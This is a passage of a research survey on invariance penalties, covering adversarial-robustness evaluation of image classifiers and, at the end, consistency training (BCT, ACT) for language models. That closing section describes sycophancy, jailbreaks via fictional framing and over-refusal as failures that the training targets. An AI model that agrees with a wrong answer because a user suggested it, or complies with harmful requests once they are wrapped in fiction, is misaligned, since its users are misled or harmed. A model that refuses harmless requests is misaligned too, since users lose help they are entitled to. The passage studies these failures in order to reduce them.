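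The main difference was how thoroughly the evaluations searched for harmful changes. Engstrom and colleagues used the evaluation code supplied with the model and found that accuracy dropped significantly when the search ran five times as long. The penalty had made the loss bumpier around some images, so harmful changes were harder to find but no rarer. The search took longer than on an ordinary network, but it still reduced accuracy to roughly the same level, zero.

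In the original experiments, Kannan and colleagues also paired randomly chosen clean images, which usually belonged to different classes, and measured high robustness on digits and house numbers. That penalty can't teach a network which changes preserve content, because the paired images have different content. Kannan and colleagues suspected that it worked by making the logits smaller. Smaller logits can also reduce the information available to guide a test's search, so the measured robustness may have been partly an artefact. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) states this general problem in its title.

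Any measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists:

$$P(\text{no permitted change causes an error})\;\le\;P(\text{no change that was tried causes an error}).$$

The gap between the two sides matters especially for invariance penalties. Training can lower the penalty on the changes its search finds either by making the network stable or by making harmful changes harder to find.

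TRADES held up better when Zhang and colleagues ran the search 50 times as long, with accuracy falling only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Their method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which other teams supplied the attacks. However, a longer search of one kind can miss weaknesses that a different search would find, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) raises that concern about TRADES.

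Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because it has fixed settings, checks automatically whether each search has converged, and covers several kinds of attack.

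The choice of test can change measured accuracy by more than most penalties do. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network had 51.31% accuracy against a single standard attack and 42.43% against AutoAttack. Another had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% against AutoAttack, so high clean accuracy is not evidence that adversarial training has worked.

### Modelling the link between style and label

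CausalAdv attributes vulnerability to attack to a statistical link between style and label. As in ReLIC's graph, content and style are independent but become dependent once the image is known. For example, if a tomato looks red in a photograph, it may be ripe or the lamp may have been red. Learning that the lamp was red makes ripeness less likely, although the lamp had no effect on the tomato.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues therefore expand the label distribution over styles,

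$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s).$$

They argue that a small perturbation can hardly change the first factor, so it must work through the second, the association between style and label in a given image. But if the image fully determines its content, as in a clear photograph of a giraffe, style adds no information about the label, so $P(Y\mid X,s)=P(Y\mid X)$. The explanation therefore applies only to ambiguous images, but networks also fail on attacked versions of clear ones. A network may learn a misleading association that the true distribution doesn't contain, but the graph doesn't explain why.

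Unlike ReLIC, CausalAdv keeps the association between style and label and tries to make it the same for clean and attacked images. Its loss is

$$\ell(h(\tilde x),y)+\gamma\,\ell(h(x),y)+\lambda\big[\ell(g(\tilde s),y)+\beta\,\ell(g(s),y)\big],$$

where $h$ is the main classifier and $g$ is a second classifier that predicts the label from estimated style features, $s$ for the clean image and $\tilde s$ for the attacked one.

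The method defines style as the directions in the representation that $h$ doesn't use, rather than through augmentations, and models variation in style as Gaussian noise. It then trains those directions to predict the label too, which is nearly the opposite of what ReLIC does with style.

The loss reduces to adversarial training when $\lambda=\gamma=0$ and is called CausalAdv-M when $\lambda>0$. CausalAdv-T replaces the label in the first term with the network's prediction for the clean image, so it becomes TRADES when $\lambda=0$. The style terms are therefore the only intended difference within each pair of rows below. The first two columns show results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, taken at its best point in training and tested with a single kind of attack. The last column is for a larger network.

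| Training | Clean | Single attack | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 54.09% |

Adding the style terms to adversarial training raised accuracy against the single attack by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1. Adding them to TRADES had smaller effects, raising accuracy against the attack by 0.9 points and lowering clean accuracy by 0.2. Under AutoAttack, the terms still raised accuracy by 2.0 points with adversarial training and 1.6 with TRADES, so the gains are less likely to be due to a weak test.

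The authors also ran a longer search against the final CausalAdv-M network, and accuracy fell from 51.82% to 48.05%. They cite this as a sign that the test works, since a stronger attack should succeed more often. The drop also means the shorter search overstated robustness by almost 4 points.

These results don't establish that the causal explanation is right. A second classifier trained on the same representation might improve robustness even if the directions it used were unrelated to lighting or texture.

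### Adding attacks to ReLIC

*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies ReLIC's argument to pretraining on unlabeled, attacked images. It builds on adversarial contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of a photograph both before and after the copies are attacked.

Their graph keeps ReLIC's arrows and adds an attacked image $\tilde X$ that depends on $X$ and on the network's parameters. Either the clean or the attacked image can serve to predict the proxy label $Y^R$. The objective adds two penalties to the contrastive loss,

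$$\ell_{\text{ACL}}+\lambda_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{AIR}}(0)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{AIR}}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The term with budget zero is meant to be ReLIC's penalty on clean copies. The other term, adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR), makes a similar comparison that involves attacked copies.

The derivation of AIR rests on the paper's equation (4),

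$$p(y^R\mid x)=p(y^R\mid\tilde x)\,p(\tilde x\mid x).$$

Even if the attacked copy contains all the information about the proxy label, the general rule is a sum over possible attacked copies,

$$p(y^R\mid x)=\sum_{\tilde x}p(y^R\mid\tilde x)\,p(\tilde x\mid x).$$

Suppose an attack produces one of two copies with equal probability, and the network assigns the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on them. The sum over both copies, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.70. The product for the first copy alone is 0.45, which is the joint probability of the label and that copy. If the attack always produced the same copy, $p(\tilde x\mid x)$ would be 1 and the equation would hold, but the extra factor would be unnecessary.

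The penalty nevertheless estimates both factors from similarities between features and compares their products under two augmentations. Equal products don't require equal factors, since $0.8\times0.3$ equals $0.4\times0.6$. The products also don't add up to 1 over the batch, so the "KL divergence" between them can be negative. For example, the two photographs in a batch could have factors $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ under one augmentation and $(0.5,0.5)$ for both under another. The products are then 0.09 for each photograph under the first augmentation and 0.25 under the second, and the penalty is −0.18. Perfect agreement gives zero, so minimizing the penalty would favor this disagreement.

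The clean term also differs from ReLIC, whose softmax compares a photograph's copy with copies of other photographs. The formula that Xu and colleagues print compares each photograph only with its own copy, then normalises over the batch. If two photographs have similarity scores of 3 and 2 with their own copies under one augmentation, and 2 and 1 under another, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269 both times. The penalty is therefore zero, even though both photographs are less similar to their copies under the second augmentation.

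Most of the measured gain doesn't depend on the questionable step in Equation (4). Xu and colleagues also tested a version that avoids the product by penalising differences in the two factors separately and adding the results. Using the product instead raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.08 to 0.29 points and clean accuracy by 0.16 to 0.89 points.

### What the two-part penalty gained

Xu and colleagues added their penalties to DynACL, a version of adversarial contrastive learning that gradually weakens its augmentations during training. They then used labels either to train a linear probe ("linear") or to train the whole network on attacked images ("full"). The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

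| Dataset and later training | Clean, DynACL | Clean, with penalties | Attack, DynACL | Attack, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, linear | 69.59% | 72.30% | 46.49% | 47.66% |
| STL-10, full | 72.14% | 73.10% | 45.64% | 48.10% |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 75.39% | 78.08% | 45.05% | 45.17% |
| CIFAR-10, full | 81.86% | 82.14% | 50.52% | 50.60% |
| CIFAR-100, linear | 45.67% | 46.84% | 19.31% | 20.45% |
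| CIFAR-100, full | 57.22% | 57.44% | 24.70% | 25.34% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in every row, unlike in the TRADES experiments. But the gains in clean accuracy are relative to DynACL, which already trains on attacked images and may have lost some clean accuracy in becoming more robust. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the benefit disappeared after full training.

The separate weights show which penalty helped. These results are for the simpler ACL method on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier.

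| Clean-copy weight $\lambda_1$ | Attacked-copy weight $\lambda_2$ | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.27% | 37.39% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 78.97% | 37.51% |
| 1 | 0 | 79.17% | 37.04% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 79.96% | 38.70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80.03% | 38.89% |

The attacked-copy term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the clean-copy term to it raised clean accuracy by 0.07 points and accuracy under attack by 0.19. On its own, the clean-copy term raised clean accuracy slightly and had no consistent effect on robustness, so invariance to style did little to protect against pixel changes.

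The comparisons with the baselines are less controlled than they appear in the tables. Xu and colleagues downloaded the pretrained ACL and DynACL networks but trained their own versions with the penalties, and their implementation left out two parts of DynACL. The reported spreads come from repeating only the later training, so they don't include chance differences in pretraining. Comparing the second and last rows of the ablation avoids the downloaded baseline and still shows gains of 1.06 points in clean accuracy and 1.38 points in accuracy under attack.

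The penalties also helped somewhat with natural corruptions, raising average accuracy at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C from 65.60% to 66.75% after full training. Accuracy remained low under low contrast and fog, which are close to what the causal model calls style. It rose only from 18.72% to 19.02% on the contrast corruption and from 27.59% to 28.74% on fog, while it reached 80.64% on JPEG-compressed images.

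The penalties lowered accuracy in some tests. When the network was pretrained on CIFAR-100 and a linear classifier was then trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, adding the penalties reduced accuracy on the most severe corruptions from 47.40% to 45.08%.

### Consistency and the point at which training stops

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. In the CausalAdv experiments, the 18-layer network with plain adversarial training dropped from 51.92% accuracy under attack at its best point to 46.38% at the end, while its clean accuracy rose from 83.56% to 84.65%. TRADES dropped only from 53.64% to 52.80% under attack. It therefore led by 6.4 points at the end of training, but by 1.7 points when both networks were compared at their best. Much of the penalty's apparent advantage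 came from limiting this decline, and early stopping gives a similar benefit without a penalty.

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that data augmentation alone can effectively prevent robust overfitting, then adds an invariance penalty to make further use of the augmented copies. According to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), the method attacks differently augmented copies of the same image and encourages the predictions for the attacked copies to agree. The copies therefore differ in style, whereas TRADES compares an image with its own attacked version, which keeps style nearly fixed. This difference brings the consistency method closer to the causal argument and makes it a supervised counterpart of AIR.

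*Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) likewise reports that a consistency penalty improves robustness and narrows the gap in robustness between training and test images. Separating the penalty's effect from that of the augmented copies would require a baseline trained with the same augmentations and stopped at its own best point.

Recent papers still use invariance penalties. *Generalist++* (2025) includes TRADES with a weight of 1 among methods for improving the clean accuracy of adversarial training, and evaluates these methods with AutoAttack. *S2O* (2026) combines a penalty on the network's weights with AR-AT, the invariance method from *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024). *S2O* reports a higher sum of clean and robust accuracy than existing methods on CIFAR-10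 and CIFAR-100.

That sum counts a point of clean accuracy the same as a point of robust accuracy. In the TRADES experiment with different weights, the sum peaks at 133.5 with a weight of 3. As the weight rises from 2 to 4, the sum varies by less than 0.4, but clean accuracy falls by 2.3 points. Two methods with almost the same sum can therefore differ noticeably in how many unaltered images they classify correctly.

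## What invariant models lose

A single accuracy figure can also hide losses on particular classes, or on later tasks that nobody has measured. An invariance penalty trains a network to ignore whatever the alterations change, and a later task may need that information. Most studies of such losses compare networks trained with different alterations, not different penalty weights. Their results are still relevant because the penalty enforces invariance to the same alterations, but they don't show how much harm the penalty would add.

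### Colour, position and orientation

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a contrastive method. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to tell upright pictures from pictures turned by 90°, 180° or 270°. The classifier was 61.1% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding random rotations by these angles to pretraining lowered its accuracy to 43.3%. Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

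Most of the drop in accuracy on the rotation task seems to come from training on rotated pictures at all, rather than from the loss making the network match differently rotated copies. When Xiao and colleagues gave both copies of a photograph the same rotation, so that the loss no longer required invariance to rotation, accuracy rose only to 45.5%. Training on rotated pictures may lower accuracy because a network that has seen only upright pictures produces unusual features for a rotated one.

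*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) divided the usual image alterations into two families. It trained one MoCo network with crops and flips, a second with colour changes, greyscale and blur, and a third with both families. The table shows how well simple models performed six tasks using each network's frozen features. The score is accuracy for the three recognition tasks and $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model predicts, for the other three.

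| Task | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | All alterations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Flower species | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 300W (facial landmarks) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (facial landmarks) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Leeds Sports Pose (body pose) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

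To find the corners of someone's eyes and mouth, a network needs information about position in the picture. On 300W, the network trained with crops and flips did worse than an untrained one, and even the network trained with the usual mixture of alterations scored 0.21 worse than the one trained with colour and blur alone.

The flower score of 0.20 probably reflects poor features in general rather than invariance to colour, even though colour helps to distinguish species. Training without crops also gave the lowest accuracy on the other two recognition tasks. The network trained with all the alterations had the highest flower accuracy of the three, although it was almost as invariant to colour as the one trained with colour and blur.

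Other evidence suggests that colour invariance can do harm. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that colour changes help with most ImageNet categories but harm the representation of flowers, and that rotation does the opposite. Xiao and colleagues found that adding rotation and texture changes to MoCo's alterations lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 81.0% to 77.9%, but raised it from 36.2% to 39.5% on iNaturalist, a collection of 1,010 species.

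Invariance training leaves some of the information it is meant to remove. On rendered scenes, Ericsson and Gouk could predict 56% of the variation in an object's colour from the network trained with colour and blur augmentations, compared with 93% from the one trained with crops and flips. For the colour of the spotlight, the figures were 22% and 91%.

### How far learned invariance reaches

Ericsson and Gouk also measured invariance directly, as the cosine similarity (at most 1) between a network's features for an original image and for an altered version of it.

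| Change | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Hue | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Real objects from new viewpoints | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Real textures in warmer or cooler light | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

None of the networks trained on rotations, but those trained on crops and flips still became somewhat invariant to rotation. They also gained some invariance to real changes of viewpoint, so learned invariance can spread to related changes. It did not spread to unrelated changes, and adding the colour alterations to crops and flips made the network less invariant to rotation.

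Sometimes it isn't obvious which changes are related. When a spotlight moved around an object, the network trained with crops and flips was more stable than the one trained with colour changes (0.90 against 0.79). A moving spotlight leaves parts of the object in darkness, so it may have a similar effect to cropping.

Robust accuracy depends on the same kind of match. Xiao and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints. The two networks with an added alteration were both trained with the same modified form of MoCo.

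| Added alteration | Clean | ObjectNet | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MoCo) | 81.0% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 38.5% | 47.7% | 60.1% |
| Rotation | 80.2% | 34.2% | 31.3% | 33.1% | 42.4% | 54.9% |
| Texture | 81.0% | 30.1% | 42.4% | 39.6% | 54.0% | 61.9% |

Rotating the training images helped with unusual viewpoints but hurt on every kind of corruption. Changing their texture helped with corruptions and did little for viewpoints. A higher corruption score may therefore be due only to training alterations that resemble the test, which is why AugMix left out operations close to the test corruptions. The rotation and texture experiments compare alterations within contrastive training, so they don't measure the effect of a separate penalty.

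### Classes that lose accuracy

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied plain augmentation with random crops. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and varied the smallest permitted crop from the whole picture down to 8% of it, averaging 20 runs per setting. Average accuracy rose as smaller crops were allowed, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. The harm can carry over to other datasets. Accuracy on one iNaturalist class fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet pretraining used random crops.

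To find out why, Balestriero and colleagues showed cropped pictures to six trained networks. The networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but for others their accuracy began to fall once the crop covered less than about half. The same alteration can therefore preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, also helped some classes and hurt others, so uneven effects are not specific to invariance.

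Some of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels, which give each picture one class even if it shows several objects or fits two classes. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with labels that allow several correct answers. They compared each class's accuracy under the strongest crops with its best accuracy under any setting. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the new ones, and no class lost more than 11 points with the new labels.

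Barn spiders were one of the classes that only appeared to lose accuracy. Their accuracy fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the new labels the strongest crops gave the highest accuracy. Some of the remaining small losses may be due to chance, since each class has only 50 test pictures and a drop of 4 points means two more mistakes.

Other losses are real. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". Because "wheel" is also an ImageNet class, the network learns to call some wheels cars. Kirichenko and colleagues examined confusions in the worst-affected classes. About 53% were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks, 21% between objects that often appear together, 16% between nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

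The car example also explains why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that were losing accuracy, but accuracy on those classes still fell. In the example, this would leave wheel images uncropped, but the network would still train on car crops that show only a wheel. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict incorrectly more often, such as "car". For each of these classes, they chose the crop setting that gave the fewest false negatives and false positives combined.

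| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for classes that lose accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The new method recovered 2.4 points on the worst-affected classes and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Using mild crops everywhere recovered 5.2 points on those classes but lowered the average by 2.1.

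Neither study added an invariance penalty. A penalty could make this confusion worse, because it would push the network to make the same prediction for the crop of the wheel and the picture of the whole car.

### Predictions that stay the same when the answer changes

A network can also be invariant to content. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet picture without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, not to an invariance penalty. One plausible reason is that once a few features are enough to predict the training labels, using more features barely lowers this loss.

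Training for robustness can make the problem worse, as Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based attack on a correctly classified image $x$ as an altered image $x^*$ for which

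$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $O$ is the label that people would give. In an ordinary attack, the prediction changes and the correct label doesn't. Here the label changes and the prediction doesn't. For example, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and robust networks still read it as a 3. (Over-refusal in language models is a similar mistake, in which a model treats a harmless request like the harmful one it resembles.)

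They made such images automatically by taking a digit, finding the most similar image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and editing the original towards it. They also edited 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

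They then compared the networks' answers with the new human labels. On digits edited automatically within a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. With a budget of 0.4, the undefended network agreed 51% of the time, and Binary-ABS, a defence designed to resist such changes, agreed 8% of the time. All these networks were 99% accurate on clean digits. The percentages are imprecise because each test used at most a few dozen edited digits.

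Proving a network robust doesn't prevent the problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test digits under any change within the 0.4 budget. On the 100 automatically edited digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the manually edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it is based on the original label, which is wrong when an edit has turned the digit into a different one.

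A small model based on theirs shows how such a network can do well on a standard test. Suppose one feature is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ and fully determines the true label. Another is $+1$ or $-1$ and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but matches it 95% of the time in a tidied-up dataset. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the true feature but not that of the misleading one. A classifier that uses only the misleading feature is therefore 95% accurate on this dataset with or without the attack, if the test always counts the original label as correct. However, its output stays the same even when someone reverses the true feature and so changes the true label.

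A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Choosing alterations that never change the content poses a similar problem, because even a simple rotation can turn a 6 into a 9.

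None of these experiments uses a style penalty. In principle, a penalty such as TRADES has the same weakness, because it penalizes differences in prediction across all the changes an attacker is allowed to make, even if the correct answer changes. Networks agreed with people more often when training combined pixel attacks with real changes of style (small rotations and shifts), but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

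### Keeping style, learning invariances and weakening the penalty

One response to these losses is to keep style in a separate part of the representation, where later tasks can use it if needed. Xiao and colleagues do this with LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning), the modified form of MoCo mentioned earlier. Its shared network feeds several feature spaces. One space is trained to be invariant to every alteration, and each of the others is trained to keep information about one alteration and be invariant to the rest.

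Suppose the alterations are rotation and colour. In the rotation space, the network has to match a photograph to the copy with the same rotation. Two other copies, whose rotations are chosen independently, count as wrong answers, as do other photographs. A network that ignores both rotation and colour represents the three copies identically, so it gives the correct one a probability of at most 1/3 and its loss is at least 1.10. It has to keep information about rotation to get a lower loss.

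When the alterations included rotation, LooC reached 65.2% on the rotation task, compared with 43.3% for MoCo. Its gains on ordinary recognition were smaller. LooC's combined spaces reached 45.9% on iNaturalist and 82.2% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 43.4% and 80.8% for a version of MoCo that Xiao and colleagues gave the same alterations and several output branches. The roughly 10-point gain on iNaturalist that they highlight comes from comparing LooC with a simpler MoCo that had fewer alterations.

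Keeping style information can also reduce the robustness that invariance was meant to provide. When the final classifier could use texture-dependent features in addition to the invariant ones, accuracy on clean images rose from 78.5% to 80.3%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 48.0% to 44.1%. The classifier had been trained on clean images, where texture is a useful clue. Adding rotation-dependent features instead of texture-dependent ones raised accuracy on corrupted images to 52.6%.

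Ericsson and Gouk train three networks with different alterations and join their features. This raised the score on 300W from 0.47, for one network with all the alterations, to 0.65. Joining three copies of that one network gave only 0.52, so most of the gain came from the different invariances. On CelebA, the three different networks scored 0.68 and the three copies 0.67, so nearly all of the gain came from using three networks. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* instead builds different invariances into different depths of one network. According to *InfoNCE* (2024), this method also adds the settings of each alteration to the representation before computing the loss.

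Another response is to learn which invariances to impose. Kirichenko and colleagues cite Augerino, which learns alterations from the training data, and other methods that choose alterations separately for each class or image. Balestriero and colleagues warn that choosing alterations to maximise average accuracy can sacrifice accuracy on a minority of classes. A method also can't identify a misleading style from training data in which that style never varies.

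The penalty can also be weakened by comparing mixtures of domains, which Chevalley and colleagues argue enforces a softer invariance than comparing the domains themselves. Suppose a network labels 90% of the pictures in one domain "giraffe" and 50% in another, a difference of 40 points. It would label 74% of the pictures "giraffe" in a batch drawn 60% from the first domain and 40% from the second, and 66% in a batch with the proportions reversed, a difference of only 8 points.

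With two domains, mixing multiplies any difference between their distributions by the same factor, here 0.2. For a squared distance, this is equivalent to multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.04. The softer penalty, like the original, is therefore zero only when the domains match exactly, and increasing $\lambda$ can cancel the softening.

### Counterfactual marginalisation

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a trained classifier still depends on a nuisance variable. Its classifiers detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, and the nuisance variables are the patient's age and sex.

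For each X-ray, a generative model based on a causal graph produces counterfactual versions, which show how it would have looked had the patient's age or sex been different. Two sexes and eight ages give 16 versions per patient. If $\tilde x_i(a)$ is the version of patient $i$'s X-ray with age and sex set to $a$, the marginalised prediction is the average

$$\bar p_i=\mathbb E_a\big[g(\tilde x_i(a))\big],$$

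where $g$ is the classifier's probability of disease.

Suppose a patient has the disease, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to every male version and 0.4 to every female one, with equal numbers of each. The average prediction is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.511. Averaging the losses instead gives 0.570, because this also penalises disagreement between the versions. The variance of the predictions is 0.04. Suppose also that the patient is male and the original X-ray gets 0.8. If doctors act on probabilities above 0.5, half the versions lead to a different decision from the original. Ibrahim and colleagues call this proportion the flip rate.

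They tested the measures on classifiers with deliberate biases. In one, they added 1 to the logit for every female patient, which multiplies her predicted odds of disease by 2.7. The ordinary loss hardly changed (0.444 to 0.443), but the loss averaged over versions rose from 0.594 to 0.771. Of nine comparisons in which they increased a bias, the ordinary loss rose in 6.3 on average, and the loss averaged over versions rose in 8.7.

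Comparing how well the classifier ranks patients within each sex would also miss this bias, because adding the same amount to every woman's score doesn't change the women's order. The flip rate and variance can be computed without knowing who has the disease, and they correlated strongly with performance gaps between groups.

Counterfactuals can also make estimates for small groups more precise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are women and a researcher wants the classifier's average prediction for women. The ordinary estimate uses only the women's 100 X-rays, whereas the counterfactual estimate uses a female version of all 1,000. If noise from the generator adds half as much variance as women's predictions already have, the variance of the estimate falls to at most 15% of its former value. This assumes that the causal graph and generator are correct. Otherwise the estimate can be biased, however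 many patients it includes.

Errors in the generator can also look like bias in the classifier. In a test on X-rays from a second dataset, even the classifier with no added bias had a flip rate of 14.3%. Some flips may reflect real dependence on age and sex, but others could come from unrealistic images or accidental changes to the signs of disease. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend validating the generator and using their measures alongside ordinary external tests.

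They did not train any classifiers with an invariance penalty, but researchers could use the same measures to compare networks trained with and without one. They would also need to report the loss, because a network that gives every input the same prediction never flips.

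## Consistency training in language models

A language model can answer a plain question well but answer badly when the prompt also contains something irrelevant. It may agree with a wrong answer because the user suggested it, which is known as sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is placed in a fictional scenario, which is one kind of jailbreak. Researchers treat both as failures of invariance, where the request is the content and the user's opinion or the fictional framing is the style.

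In language models, the altered copy of an input is a prompt with a cue added. Clean performance includes both accuracy on ordinary questions and how often the model answers harmless requests. Refusing such requests is called over-refusal. It matters because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, just as a constant classifier never changes its prediction when an input is altered.

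Pairs of inputs with the same content are easier to build from text than from images. Cropping a photograph can remove the object to be classified, but deleting "I think the answer is B" from a prompt leaves the question unchanged.

### Training on the model's own clean answers

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with the reasoning that models write before they answer. When a prompt hints at an answer, models often justify that answer in their reasoning without mentioning the hint.

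Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) first asks the model the plain question and saves its reply. It then adds a cue and fine-tunes the model to give the saved reply to the cued prompt. If $x$ is the plain prompt, $\tilde x$ the cued one and $p_0$ the model before training, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x).$$

As in stability training, this cross-entropy is the sum of a KL divergence, here $\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x))$, and an entropy term. But the saved replies never change, so the entropy is constant and only the KL divergence affects training.

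BCT has the same form as plain augmentation, except that the model's own reply to the plain question replaces the correct label. It therefore needs no correct answers, but if the model gets the plain question wrong, BCT trains it to make the same mistake when the cue is present.

Chua and colleagues randomly choose the answer that each cue suggests, so some cues are correct. If every cue were wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Random assignment also makes the cue an intervention in the sense of $do(S=s)$, although they don't describe it that way.

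GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained only on prompts with suggested answers, then tested on new questions with nine kinds of cue. For most cues, the score is how much more often the model gives a particular wrong answer when the cue points to it. For the "Are you sure?" and answer-order tests, the score is how often the model changes its answer. The control model was trained on its own replies to prompts without cues.

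| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrongly labelled example in the prompt | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

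The control accounts for about a third of the improvement, both on the trained cue and on the average of the others. BCT did no better than the control on answer order, perhaps because that test contains no added text for the model to ignore. The reduction on untrained cues was 37% when training used varied phrasings of the suggestion, but 20% when it used only one.

### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works on the model's internal features. At every layer, a language model holds a vector for each token, which is a word or part of one. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the distance between these vectors for the cued and plain prompts:

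$$\mathbb E_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. The second term is a frozen target, so training can't reduce the loss by shrinking both sets of features, as it could with an ordinary squared distance.

ACT averages over only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the user gives an opinion and then asks a question, ACT compares only the vectors for the question. Training on all positions proved unstable. ACT is weaker when the cue comes last, because few shared tokens follow it.

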